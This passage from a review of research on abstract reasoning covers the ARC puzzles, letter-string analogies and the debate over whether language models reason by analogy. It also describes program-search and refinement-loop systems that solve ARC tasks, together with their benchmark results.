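Johnson and colleagues argue that these findings are a problem for the standard version of the program account, which holds that people think in an inner language with a fixed set of basic operations. A small set could hardly cover such varied descriptions. What counts as an object also changes between puzzles, since the same group of cells may be one object in one task and two in another. They suggest that people use ordinary language to come up with possible rules. The evidence for this is indirect, because a description written afterwards shows how someone explains a rule, not necessarily how they found it.

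Ahn and colleagues' results favour a weaker version of the program account, in which people look for rules and complicated rules are harder to find. Among their 220 online workers, a task's difficulty had a correlation of 0.61 with the researchers' rating of how complex its rule was, and almost none with grid size or the number of colours. As participants worked through as many as 75 tasks, they started their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because they were getting tired.

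### Passing a rule on in words

If people can hold an ARC rule as a sort of program, they should be able to explain it to someone else. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a two-player game, which produced a collection called LARC, the Language-complete ARC. A describer sees the examples and writes instructions in three parts: what to expect in the input, how large the output should be, and what to do. The describer must then solve the task, or the researchers discard the instructions. A builder receives only the instructions and a new input, and has to draw the output.

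For the row-filling puzzle with the single coloured cell, a describer might write: "You will see one coloured square on a black grid. The output is the same size. Fill the square's whole row with its colour. You should end up with one stripe."

For 354 of the 400 training tasks, or 88%, at least one set of instructions enabled another person to draw the right answer. People following the instructions succeeded in only about half of their attempts, but the result means that people can explain most of these rules in plain words, without the pictures.

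The instructions resemble computer programs in some ways. People wrote the equivalent of loops ("keep going until") and logical tests without being told to think like programmers. But they used a much wider range of concepts than programmers usually include in the small special-purpose languages they write for such puzzles. Phrases about what to look for, and phrases for checking the result, were about as common as the steps. In the example above, only the third sentence is a step. Acquaviva and colleagues conclude that describers expect their instructions to be ambiguous and add extra information so that the builder can choose the right reading. Program-writing systems of the time benefited somewhat from the instructions but could not make full use of them.

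### Where people and machines go wrong

Errors on ARC are informative because the solver draws the whole answer. Johnson and colleagues compared people's mistakes with those of the program that won the 2020 competition. On the alignment puzzle, people's wrong answers usually had the right shapes and colours and were aligned correctly in one direction. The program also got the colours right, but it badly stretched some shapes and wrapped one around the edge of the grid. People had understood most of the rule, while the program had combined operations without taking objects into account.

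LeGris and colleagues compared people with two language-model systems from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted the output grid directly, while the other system used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 candidate programs per task. About 90% of the systems' wrong answers had the right grid size, compared with 73.5% of people's on the evaluation tasks. Copies of a grid already on the screen made up 9.2% of people's errors and at most 3.5% of each system's. Some of those copies may have come from people who had given up.

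Wrong answers of the right size differed from the correct grid by about 19% on average, for people and for both machines. But people's wrong grids differed from the machines' by about 25%, and LeGris and colleagues infer from this that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two people's wrong answers to a hard task often differ as well. LeGris and colleagues also found that a second attempt raised people's score on the evaluation tasks by about a quarter, and the machines' by less than a tenth. But people made their second attempt knowing that the first was wrong, whereas the GPT-4o system chose its guesses in advance by a vote among its programs.

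Different people often make the same mistake. Ahn and colleagues found that in one pattern-completion task 54 participants drew the correct grid on their first attempt, while more drew one of just three wrong grids. On another task, where the solver must turn every group of fewer than three connected cells green, two wrong answers kept recurring, and most of the people who gave them did so without hesitating. These participants had apparently settled on a rule other than the designer's. Because a grid alone does not show which rule someone followed, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) looks at more than accuracy when it compares people with reasoning models. A few tasks allow more than one reasonable rule, which is partly why ARC Prize gives people and machines two attempts.

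## Letter-string analogies and the dispute over language models

If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because they read the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". But ijd also fits if the rule is "make the last letter a d", and so does ijk if the rule is "turn every c into a d". As in an ARC task, the solver has to choose among several rules that fit. The solver must also match the parts of the second string to the parts of the first, which is why psychologists class the puzzle as an analogy.

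The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string analogies in the 1980s. He wanted a domain so small that solvers need almost no outside knowledge, only the order of the alphabet and notions such as "next", "last" and "opposite". He and Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that solves these analogies. Copycat has a network of related concepts (the Slipnet), a workspace that holds the strings, and many small agents that look for patterns in them. When an agent finds a pattern, the matching concept in the Slipnet becomes active and can activate its neighbours.

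Copycat can revise a rule that does not work. Suppose abc changes to abd and the program must change xyz in the same way. The obvious rule, replacing the last letter with its successor, fails because z has no successor. But abc begins the alphabet and xyz ends it, which activates the concept "opposite". Then, as Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) explain in *ARCANA*, "successor" can slip to "predecessor", and the program changes the first letter instead of the last, giving wyz.

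Mitchell had also criticised a rival program, ACME, for relying on descriptions that its developers tailored to each problem. Burns and Holyoak (1994) responded by running ACME on Copycat's puzzles, where it gave the most common human answers and a few that Copycat could not produce. Keith Holyoak and Mitchell disagreed again thirty years later, over language models.

### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy. They tested it zero-shot, meaning without training it on the task. Their letter strings used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a duplicate or sorting the letters. They made some problems harder by doubling the letters of the second string, reversing it, or replacing it with words. (If abc becomes abd, then "cold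 cool warm" becomes "cold cool hot".)

GPT-3 did better on letter-string analogies than the average of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 1.76 times their odds of answering correctly. Both did worse as the problems became more complicated, and they tended to do badly on the same types of problem (a correlation of 0.7). GPT-3 also beat 40 students on digit matrices, a version of Raven's test that Webb and colleagues wrote in numbers so that nobody could have seen it before. People did better than GPT-3 on analogies between short stories. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy that its developers had not specifically trained.

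### The same puzzle in a different alphabet

Letter-string puzzles appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 may have learned from similar ones. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposes a general way to test language models for this, using counterfactual tasks. These keep the reasoning of a familiar task but change a condition people usually assume, for example by doing arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. A solver with a general method should do about as well on the altered version, while one that depends on familiar material should do worse.

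Researchers can vary the conditions of letter-string problems by changing the order of the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave solvers a shuffled alphabet with each problem. The middle row below shows the successor rule applied to the shuffled alphabet, and the last row shows a move of two letters instead of one.

```
ordinary alphabet     abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz
shuffled alphabet     xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

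                      example         question    answer
ordinary              abcd -> abce    ijkl        ijkm
shuffled              xylk -> xylw    tnjr        tnjq
shuffled, two steps   xylk -> xylb    tnjr        tnja
```

In the shuffled alphabet, w comes right after k, so the rule in the middle row is still "replace the last letter with the next one". The letter after r in the shuffled alphabet is q. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet instead counts twelve places from k to w and finds no letter twelve places after r.

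Hodel and West tested problems that combined the shuffled alphabet with the two-step interval. The 121 University of Washington students who took part did about as well as on the original problems, but GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types. It still did well on the other two, removing duplicates and sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the question.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also replaced the letters with symbols. Across all versions, 136 people recruited online solved 75% of the problems, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People's accuracy barely changed across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell as more letters moved and fell sharply with symbols. The models could mostly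 follow the new alphabets, and GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time when asked directly which letter came next.

People and models also made different mistakes. About 39% of people's wrong answers followed some other rule that fitted the example, such as "make the last letter an e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

A longer study, Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), weakened the contrast in one respect. People solved only 32% and 26% of letter strings with two and three complications, so the models had much less room to fall behind. But the study also extended the method to digit matrices by letting the missing number be in any cell instead of always the last. People scored 71.5% on the original matrices and 77.1% on the altered ones, while GPT-4 fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, though it had no trouble locating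 the gap when asked. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4, which is evidence that it had not simply memorised number patterns.

On the 18 story analogies, GPT-4 was right every time when the correct story came first and 72% of the time when it came second. People scored 78% either way.

### Was it only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered that the shuffled alphabet tests something besides analogy. The solver has to count precisely to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. Webb and colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run code. In the two-step problem above, the code turns xylk and xylb into the positions 1 2 3 4 and 1 2 3 6. The last number has gone up by two, so tnjr, at positions 9 10 11 12, becomes 9 10 11 14, or tnja.

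In the published version of the reply, Webb and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the shuffled problems without code and did about as well as people with it, though nobody had told it to use code or mentioned positions. When they instructed the same system not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the code made the difference. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped somewhat but left it well below people. In the first round of the experiment, GPT-4 got nine out of ten problems wrong on one type where it usually did not run the code. A second, newly made-up shuffled alphabet gave nearly identical results, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation.

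Lewis and Mitchell did not accept that the problems require counting. A solver needs to know only that q follows r in the list, not that r is the twelfth letter. They had meant to test whether a solver can apply "next" to an unfamiliar order. Hofstadter and Mitchell had excluded arithmetic from the domain decades earlier. Webb and colleagues concede that people don't solve these problems by writing code, but argue that restating an unfamiliar problem in familiar terms is a normal part of human analogy too.

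GPT-4 answered questions about the next letter almost perfectly, but when Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters of the shuffled alphabet were, it was right only 10.8% of the time. Its success on the first task therefore does not necessarily contradict the claim that it could not count. An analogy requires both skills, because the solver must first recognise the step from k to w and then take the same step from r.

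The two sides agree on most of the facts. GPT-4 could not solve the shuffled problems unaided but could solve many of them with code. The experiments also showed that its scores on ordinary letter strings did not reliably predict how it would do when the same rules were applied to an alphabet in an unfamiliar order. The two sides disagree about whether working with a new alphabet is part of analogical reasoning or a separate skill that it happens to require.

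Poor counting cannot explain all of the models' failures, since moving the gap in a digit matrix adds nothing to count. Models trained to continue a text might also be bad at filling in its middle. A defender can always propose a missing sub-skill like this, but the explanation is supported only if the score recovers when someone supplies that sub-skill. Webb and colleagues showed this for counting in GPT-4, but the studies include no such experiment for the moved gap.

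### Children, adults and later models

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Each solved the same five short problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

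| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did at least slightly better than the children in the Latin alphabet, and all four did worse with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then tested the sub-skills separately. All the models had more trouble naming the letter two places away than the adjacent one, which supports the counting explanation. But Claude 3.5 found neighbouring letters about equally well in all three alphabets and still did worse on analogies with symbols. The models had no difficulty with rules that only repeat a letter, which don't depend on alphabetical order.

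Models had particular trouble going backwards, possibly because they learn by predicting what comes next. They struggle with this even in the ordinary alphabet. In the 2026 study *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a small Gemma model saw two examples of a rule that replaces the first letter with its predecessor. It then got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter right every time.

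Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to ten tokens (word fragments), which left no room for intermediate reasoning, while people could take their time. The results therefore show how well models of 2024 answered immediately. None of these letter-string studies included a reasoning model, which should have much less trouble with shuffled alphabets. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 benchmark study, reasoning models answered between 83% and 91% of the analogy questions correctly but did worse on deduction. Changing a familiar test could still cause failures. On I-RAVEN-X, o3-mini fell to near chance, and in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) the best model solved all ten variations of fewer than 24% of the ARC-style tasks.

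### Analogies between distant domains

Letter strings all resemble one another, so these puzzles only test analogies between similar things. Chen and colleagues built ARCANA, published in October 2026, to test far analogies, which connect things that look nothing alike. Its 200 tasks use the ARC format, but each grid puzzle represents something from the real world, such as candles burning down on a cake, a pulley or a cat. In one task, teal cells stand for ice, blue cells for cold water and red cells for hot water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the resulting cold water fills as many cells as the ice and hot water did together.

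Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, of which 58% were exactly right. Another 11% followed the right rule but had errors in one or two cells. Of the tasks, 93.5% were solved by at least two people. Chen and colleagues also tested four models from late 2025. They counted a task as solved if any of a model's twelve attempts succeeded, while each person had only one attempt. GPT 5.2 solved 48% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 29%, Grok 4.1 Fast 19% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%. The comparison between models is less reliable than the gap between models and people, because the testers left each model at its default amount of reasoning. The models were also about a year old when the benchmark appeared.

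Finding the analogy seems to matter. Gemini 3 Pro always recognised the pulley in the pulley tasks and solved 67% of them, whereas GPT 5.2 never recognised it and solved none. People who described the right analogy were also more likely to draw the right grid. The association was only moderate (0.39), since a person can recognise melting ice and still miscount the cells.

ARC excludes learned facts so that knowledge cannot explain a solver's success, but ARCANA depends on them. One task represents Kepler's second law, the rule that a line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of six students solved it. Someone who has forgotten the law has to rediscover it from the grids, so a person may fail for lack of knowledge. That is an unlikely explanation when models fail, because they are trained on so much physics text. They more likely have trouble recognising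 a planet's orbit in a few coloured cells, or working out the output grid afterwards.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the models' results with a method modelled on Copycat. Gemini 3 Pro suggests what a grid might represent and then suggests ideas related to each possibility. GPT 5.2 writes a program for each idea, and the system revises the programs that fail on the examples. It solved 9 of 17 tasks that the models had mostly failed when asked directly. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, because the system had up to five rounds of revision on each task.

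## Searching for a program that fits the examples

Chen and colleagues' system uses a version of program search, which generates many candidate programs and keeps those that reproduce the examples. A program search won the first ARC competition in 2020, when developers still wrote the programs' building blocks by hand. Language models now write whole programs. With either approach, a program can reproduce every example and still give the wrong answer on the test input.

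### Hand-written grid operations

The 2020 competition ran for three months on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that the winner wrote 142 grid operations by hand. One separates the objects in a grid from the background, others rotate or reflect the grid, and another picks out the object with the most coloured cells. The winner's program joined these operations into chains, ran them on the demonstration inputs, and looked for chains that produced the right outputs.

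A library of five operations is enough to show how the search works on the row-filling puzzle, in which a single coloured cell spreads along its row.

```
fill_row      colour the whole row of each coloured cell
fill_column   colour the whole column of each coloured cell
fill_edge     if a coloured cell is on the top or bottom edge,
              colour that whole edge
rotate        turn the grid a quarter turn clockwise
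mirror        flip the grid from left to right
```

Five programs have only one step. `fill_column` fails on the first demonstration because it turns the middle column blue instead of the top row, and `rotate` and `mirror` fail too. The other two, `fill_row` and `fill_edge`, reproduce both demonstrations. On the test input, where the green cell is in the middle row, `fill_row` gives the right answer and `fill_edge` leaves the grid unchanged. Some longer programs have the same effect as `fill_row`, such as `rotate`, then `fill_column`, then `rotate` three more times.

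With b operations, there are bⁿ programs of n steps. The last column of the table is calculated for a computer that tests a million programs a second.

| Steps | 5 operations | 142 operations | Time to test all programs with 142 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 142 | less than a second |
| 2 | 25 | 20,164 | less than a second |
| 3 | 125 | 2,863,288 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 625 | 406,586,896 | 7 minutes |
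| 5 | 3,125 | about 58 billion | 16 hours |
| 6 | 15,625 | about 8.2 trillion | 95 days |

A real search can skip programs that duplicate others, so these numbers are upper limits. Even so, a larger library can express more rules but takes longer to search, so the search can cover only short programs.

*Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) tested the winner's search on 31 tasks that involve moving objects. Its successful searches explored about 2.2 million distinct points on average. It found programs that fitted the demonstrations of 21 tasks, but only 15 gave the right test output. The other six, like `fill_edge`, fitted the demonstrations but failed the test. The paper's own solver, ARGA, describes a grid as a set of related objects. It explored about a thousandth as many points, though it solved slightly fewer tasks of most other kinds.

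According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), the 2020 winner solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks, and combining it with the runner-up, which searched a different library, would have raised that to 31%. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* says that even a much larger library would probably not bring such a search close to human performance.

### Language models as programmers

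A language model does not need a library, because it can write a program in an ordinary programming language. For the row-filling puzzle, this Python function is enough:

```
def transform(grid):
    return [[max(row)] * len(row) for row in grid]
```

The program fills each row with the largest number in that row, which is 0 if the row is empty and the colour of the cell otherwise. A model trained on a lot of human code writes plausible programs far more often than a search that combines operations blindly, so it needs far fewer attempts.

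In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task, ran them on the demonstrations, and had the model revise some of those that failed. ARC Prize credits this system with a score of 43%. Writing many programs helps even when each one is unlikely to be right. If each program independently has a probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of k programs is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at one in a thousand, ten programs succeed about 1% of the time and 2,048 programs about 87% of the time. But each additional program adds less than the one before, and if the model never comes up with the right idea, p is zero and more attempts don't help.

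Later systems go through several rounds of revision, using the mistakes of one round to guide the next. This is a refinement loop, which means repeatedly proposing an answer, checking it against feedback and improving it, separately for each puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) considered it the central theme of that year's progress. A typical loop works like this:

1. Show a language model the demonstrations and ask for several candidate programs.
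2. Run each program on the demonstration inputs.
3. Score each program by how many output grids it gets right, and then by how many cells.
4. If enough programs reproduce every demonstration, go to step 6. Otherwise show the model the best programs with their mistakes and ask for better ones.
5. Return to step 2, unless the budget has run out.
6. Run the best programs on the test input and submit two different answers.

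### Evolving Python, then English

Jeremy Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, compares this process to evolution. His 2024 system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python functions per task over four generations, with each generation descended from the best functions of the previous one. He noticed that selecting only the best can discard a useful idea. If thirty functions solve the first two examples and one solves only the third, the top ten will all come from the thirty. So he also gave the model several functions at once, including at least one that solved the first example, one that solved the second, and so on, and asked it to combine them.

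Berman used 60 training tasks to test whether several generations work better than one. One generation of 200 functions solved 42 tasks, and four generations of 50 solved 45. The difference could easily be due to chance, although he reports that most of the tasks solved only by the four-generation run were solved in its later generations. The full system solved 53.6% of ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks.

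In 2025 he kept this design but replaced the Python functions with rules in plain English. He explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that many rules in ARC-AGI-2 are too complicated to express neatly in code. The model Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a task, and other copies of the model apply each set to the demonstration inputs. If no set gets every demonstration right, the system revises the best five separately, then writes five more that combine the best ideas so far. It solved 79.6% of ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task and 29.4% of ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

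However, English rules are harder to evaluate than Python functions, which give the same output every time. A model can misapply a correct English rule, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the rule is wrong. It is also unclear how much the change of language helped, because Berman switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a much stronger reasoning model at the same time. The AI company Imbue later tried using only English rules in its own loop, but its *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports no significant improvement and much higher costs. Imbue settled on having the model explain the rule in English before writing it in Python.

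### Training the model on its own attempts

Berman's loops left the language model unchanged. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) presents SOAR, a system that also trains the model on the programs it writes. For each of the 400 public training tasks, the model writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 revisions. The researchers train it on a selection of these, and the improved model searches again.

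Most of the programs are wrong, but SOAR can use them too. Suppose the model's program for the row-filling puzzle colours the cell's column instead of its row. SOAR replaces the puzzle's outputs with the grids the program drew, so the program is now a correct solution to a new puzzle, "fill the column". In tests by Pourcel and colleagues, a mid-sized model solved 29.3% of the training tasks before any training, 34.7% after training on correct programs alone, and 36.5% after training on a mixture that included relabelled failures. The training data came from these same tasks, so the gains don't show how much the training helps on new puzzles.

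The results on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are better evidence. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), solved 1% of them in a single attempt and 14.3% with search and revision. It solved 36.3% after training, which included two rounds on the evaluation tasks themselves, using the demonstrations but not the answers. The best single model solved 45.5%, and voting among the programs of all five models raised this to 52%. The models may have seen some of these public tasks before SOAR began.

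Search alone had stopped helping the smallest model after about 5,200 attempts, and training let it improve further. But the approach did not transfer easily to ARC-AGI-2. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work that included extending SOAR to this harder benchmark and ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set.

### Choosing among programs that fit

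As models improved, choosing the right program became a larger part of the problem. The startup Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that writes code, runs it and repairs the errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the system also combines several independent runs. Agreement between runs is evidence that an answer is right, because correct programs all produce the same test output, while programs that fit the examples by accident tend to produce different wrong ones.

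ARC Prize confirmed in December 2025 that Poetiq's loop, which uses Gemini 3 Pro, solved 54% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at about $31 per task. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% at $0.81 per task. The previous record was 45%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives its cost as $77.16 per task. Poetiq's loop therefore scored higher than Deep Think at less than half the cost, although it cost about 38 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro alone.

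Another way to choose a program is Imbue's score, which gives 90% for reproducing the demonstrations, 7% for how well the program seems to apply to the test inputs (as judged by a reasoning model), and 3% for simplicity. The test inputs are considered because a program can fit every demonstration and still fail on them. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, every demonstration has a red dividing line with a pattern on its left. In one test input the line is yellow and covers only part of the height, and in another it is green and the pattern is on its right. A program that looks for a red line passes every demonstration and fails on both test inputs. Short programs with few fixed colours score higher on simplicity, so a program for the row-filling puzzle that handles blue and red as separate cases would lose points. Imbue found that simpler programs were slightly more likely to be right, but does not report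 how much each part of the score contributed.

The loops can be compared with the models they use:

| Loop | Model | Puzzles | Model alone | With loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 14% | 53.6% |
| SOAR without training | Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | ARC-AGI-1, public | 1% | 14.3% |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 31% | 54% |
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | ARC-AGI-2, public | 12.1% | 34.0% |
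| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2, public | 34.0% | 61.4% |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, public | 88.1% | 95.1% |

Imbue used the same loop and prompts with all three models, and the final scores ranged from 34% to 95%, so the model matters more than the loop. The loop also repaired a larger share of the stronger models' failures. It solved about a quarter of the tasks that Kimi K2.5 had failed, two fifths for Gemini 3 Flash, and almost three fifths for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

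Part of the search now happens inside the models. Chollet and colleagues suggest treating a reasoning model's chain of intermediate steps as a program in natural language, which the model lengthens as it explores and checks ideas. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same task. The number of candidates fell from millions in 2020 to 40 in Berman's second system, but this count therefore understates how much the newer systems search.

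### Search without a neural network

AlexNot, a 2026 system by Case and Danger, uses no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes their attempt to find out how far a purely symbolic program could get, meaning one whose knowledge is all explicit code. Like Berman's system, AlexNot evolves programs, but it gets suggested changes from hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge instead of from a language model.

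It prefers the program that compresses the puzzle best, weighing a program's errors against its length. A program for the row-filling puzzle with separate cases for blue and red is longer than `fill_row` and no more accurate, so it ranks lower. `fill_row` and `fill_edge` are equally short and fit equally well, so compression cannot choose between them. AlexNot keeps a range of probable answers rather than a single best one. Since ARC allows two attempts, a solver that keeps both rules could submit both grids.

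AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. The third-placed team in the 2025 competition scored 12.64% on the private tasks, but Case and Danger estimate that it spent more than 5,000 times as much per task. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because anyone can inspect the public tasks.

AlexNot is fast enough to run beside a neural solver. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the competition's final private tasks. The leaderboard uses different hidden tasks, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough estimate of what AlexNot added. Case and Danger see the result as evidence that the two approaches solve different puzzles, and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

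### How much of the knowledge is human?

A common objection to these systems is that people did much of the abstraction in advance. It applies most strongly to the 2020 winner, whose author developed its library by first solving 200 ARC tasks by hand. Choosing "extract the largest object" from a list is much easier than realising that the largest object matters. In Chollet's terms, the program's skill came mostly from its priors and its author's experience.

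Prompts can also contain human knowledge. Berman tried many worked examples and put the one that helped most into every prompt. Imbue started from Poetiq's prompts and added a second version of each output grid with the changed cells highlighted, to show the model where to look. When a critic pointed out that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC, the company replied that the larger system behind the solver is general and not limited to puzzles. ARC Prize agrees that the loops it has seen are specialised, but expects general versions to follow.

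ARC allows developers to build in Core Knowledge, and a detector for objects or symmetry supplies no more than that. But a library should also help with rules its author did not have in mind, and the hand-written ones do this poorly. The solver in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, which also uses a purpose-built set of operations, solved 13.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks but only 3.5% of the evaluation tasks. The evaluation tasks are harder, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

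Language models remove the need for hand-written operations, but they still depend on human knowledge. SOAR's developers wrote no operations or solutions, but its models had already learned to program from code that people wrote. Anyone can read AlexNot's detectors, so its low score is easier to interpret than the language models' much higher scores. Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to recover known differential equations from noisy data, which is some evidence that its search can work beyond coloured grids.

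Refinement loops can be used on other problems if there is a way to check an answer. Berman pointed out in 2024 that ARC is unusual because running a program on the demonstrations immediately shows whether it fits them. Imbue originally developed its loop to improve the prompts of a tool that finds mistakes in AI-written code. For that task, it has to create the check itself by generating and labelling examples of faulty code.

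## Writing the rule or predicting the answer: a 2024 comparison

Program search is a form of induction. The alternative, transduction, predicts the output grid directly. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman pioneered transduction on ARC in late 2023, and researchers soon noticed that it solved largely different tasks from program search. But the systems also differed in model, training data and computing power, any of which could explain the difference.

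In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, first released in November 2024, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the same artificial puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program for each puzzle, and the other learned to write the output grid.

### Both routes on one puzzle

The numbers stand for the same colours as before.

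```
                  input      output

demonstration 1   0 1 0      1 1
                  1 0 0
                  0 0 0

demonstration 2   3 0 3      3 3 3 3
                  0 3 0
                  0 0 3

test              2 0 2
                  0 2 0        ?
                  2 0 2
```

The output has one cell for every coloured cell in the input, so the answer is a row of five red cells. Here are three rules that an induction model's programs might contain:

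| Rule in the program | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| one cell for each row that contains colour | 1 1 | 3 3 3 (wrong) | not run |
| one cell more than the colour's number | 1 1 | 3 3 3 3 | 2 2 2 |
| one cell for each coloured cell | 1 1 | 3 3 3 3 | 2 2 2 2 2 |

Running the programs on the demonstrations removes the one that counts rows, but the one that uses the colour's number passes by accident, because blue is number 1 and has two cells while green is number 3 and has four. Li and colleagues call such a program a false positive. In their experiment, about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations were false positives. About half of these were on puzzles where most of the fitting programs gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have outvoted them.

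The transduction model reads the same grids as text, one number at a time, and writes 2, then 2 again. After each number it must either write another 2 or end the grid. To stop after the fifth 2, it needs an exact count, which a program gets from one line of code. The model keeps the 20 most probable partial answers as it writes, but it cannot test any of them against the demonstrations. It always produces an answer, but the induction model may write thousands of programs without finding one that fits the demonstrations.

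Li's team combined the two by trying induction first and using the predicted grid only if no program reproduced the demonstrations.

### Where the training puzzles came from

Training a network this way takes far more puzzles than the 400 public training tasks. In April 2024, Hodel published Re-ARC in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*. Re-ARC has a generator for each of those 400 tasks, which is a short program that makes new examples of the task. For the row-filling puzzle, the generator would pick a grid size, a colour and a position at random, draw the cell in the input and fill the row in the output. Rotating the existing examples by 90 degrees would not work, because row-filling would become column-filling.

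Every generator can make at least 10,000 different examples. Hodel let grid sizes, colours and numbers of objects vary wherever the rule allowed it, even when the original examples kept them constant. The user can set the difficulty as a range between 0 and 1. For instance, if a grid may have 1 to 30 rows, a range from 1/3 to 1 gives 10 to 30 rows.

To filter out bad examples, Hodel wrote a verifier for each task, a separate program that solves it. The verifiers solve the original examples, with exceptions in 11 tasks. Re-ARC keeps a generated example only if the verifier turns its input into its output. This catches mistakes such as an object that accidentally hides another one the rule depends on. Hodel acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee a person could solve the example.

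Re-ARC makes new examples of existing rules, but Li's team also wanted new rules. Their method, BARC, starts from 100 programs written by hand, called seeds. Each seed contains an English description of an ARC training task, a function that solves it and a function that generates random inputs for it. A language model reads several descriptions and writes a new one that mixes or alters their ideas. It then looks at the seeds with the most similar descriptions and writes the two functions for the new puzzle. Given one seed about cropping a shape and another about counting cells, it might invent a puzzle about cropping the shape with the most cells.

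BARC then runs both functions to produce the grids, which also checks that the code works. Because one fixed function computes all the outputs, every puzzle has a consistent rule, but the examples may not be enough to identify it, as the counting puzzle shows. ARC-TGI, a later collection of 461 generators, addresses this by checking a puzzle's examples together. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, explain that its generators reject sets of examples that are invalid or ambiguous. A good check of this kind would reject the counting puzzle unless at least one demonstration broke the link between the colour's number and the count.

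Both of Li's models improved as the number of generated puzzles rose from 20,000 to 100,000. Adding seeds while keeping the total at 40,000 puzzles made little difference, and Li and colleagues suggest that a modest number of seeds covers most of the important concepts. They also acknowledge that the system's knowledge comes from people, through the seeds and through a library of routines for tasks such as extracting objects and detecting symmetry.

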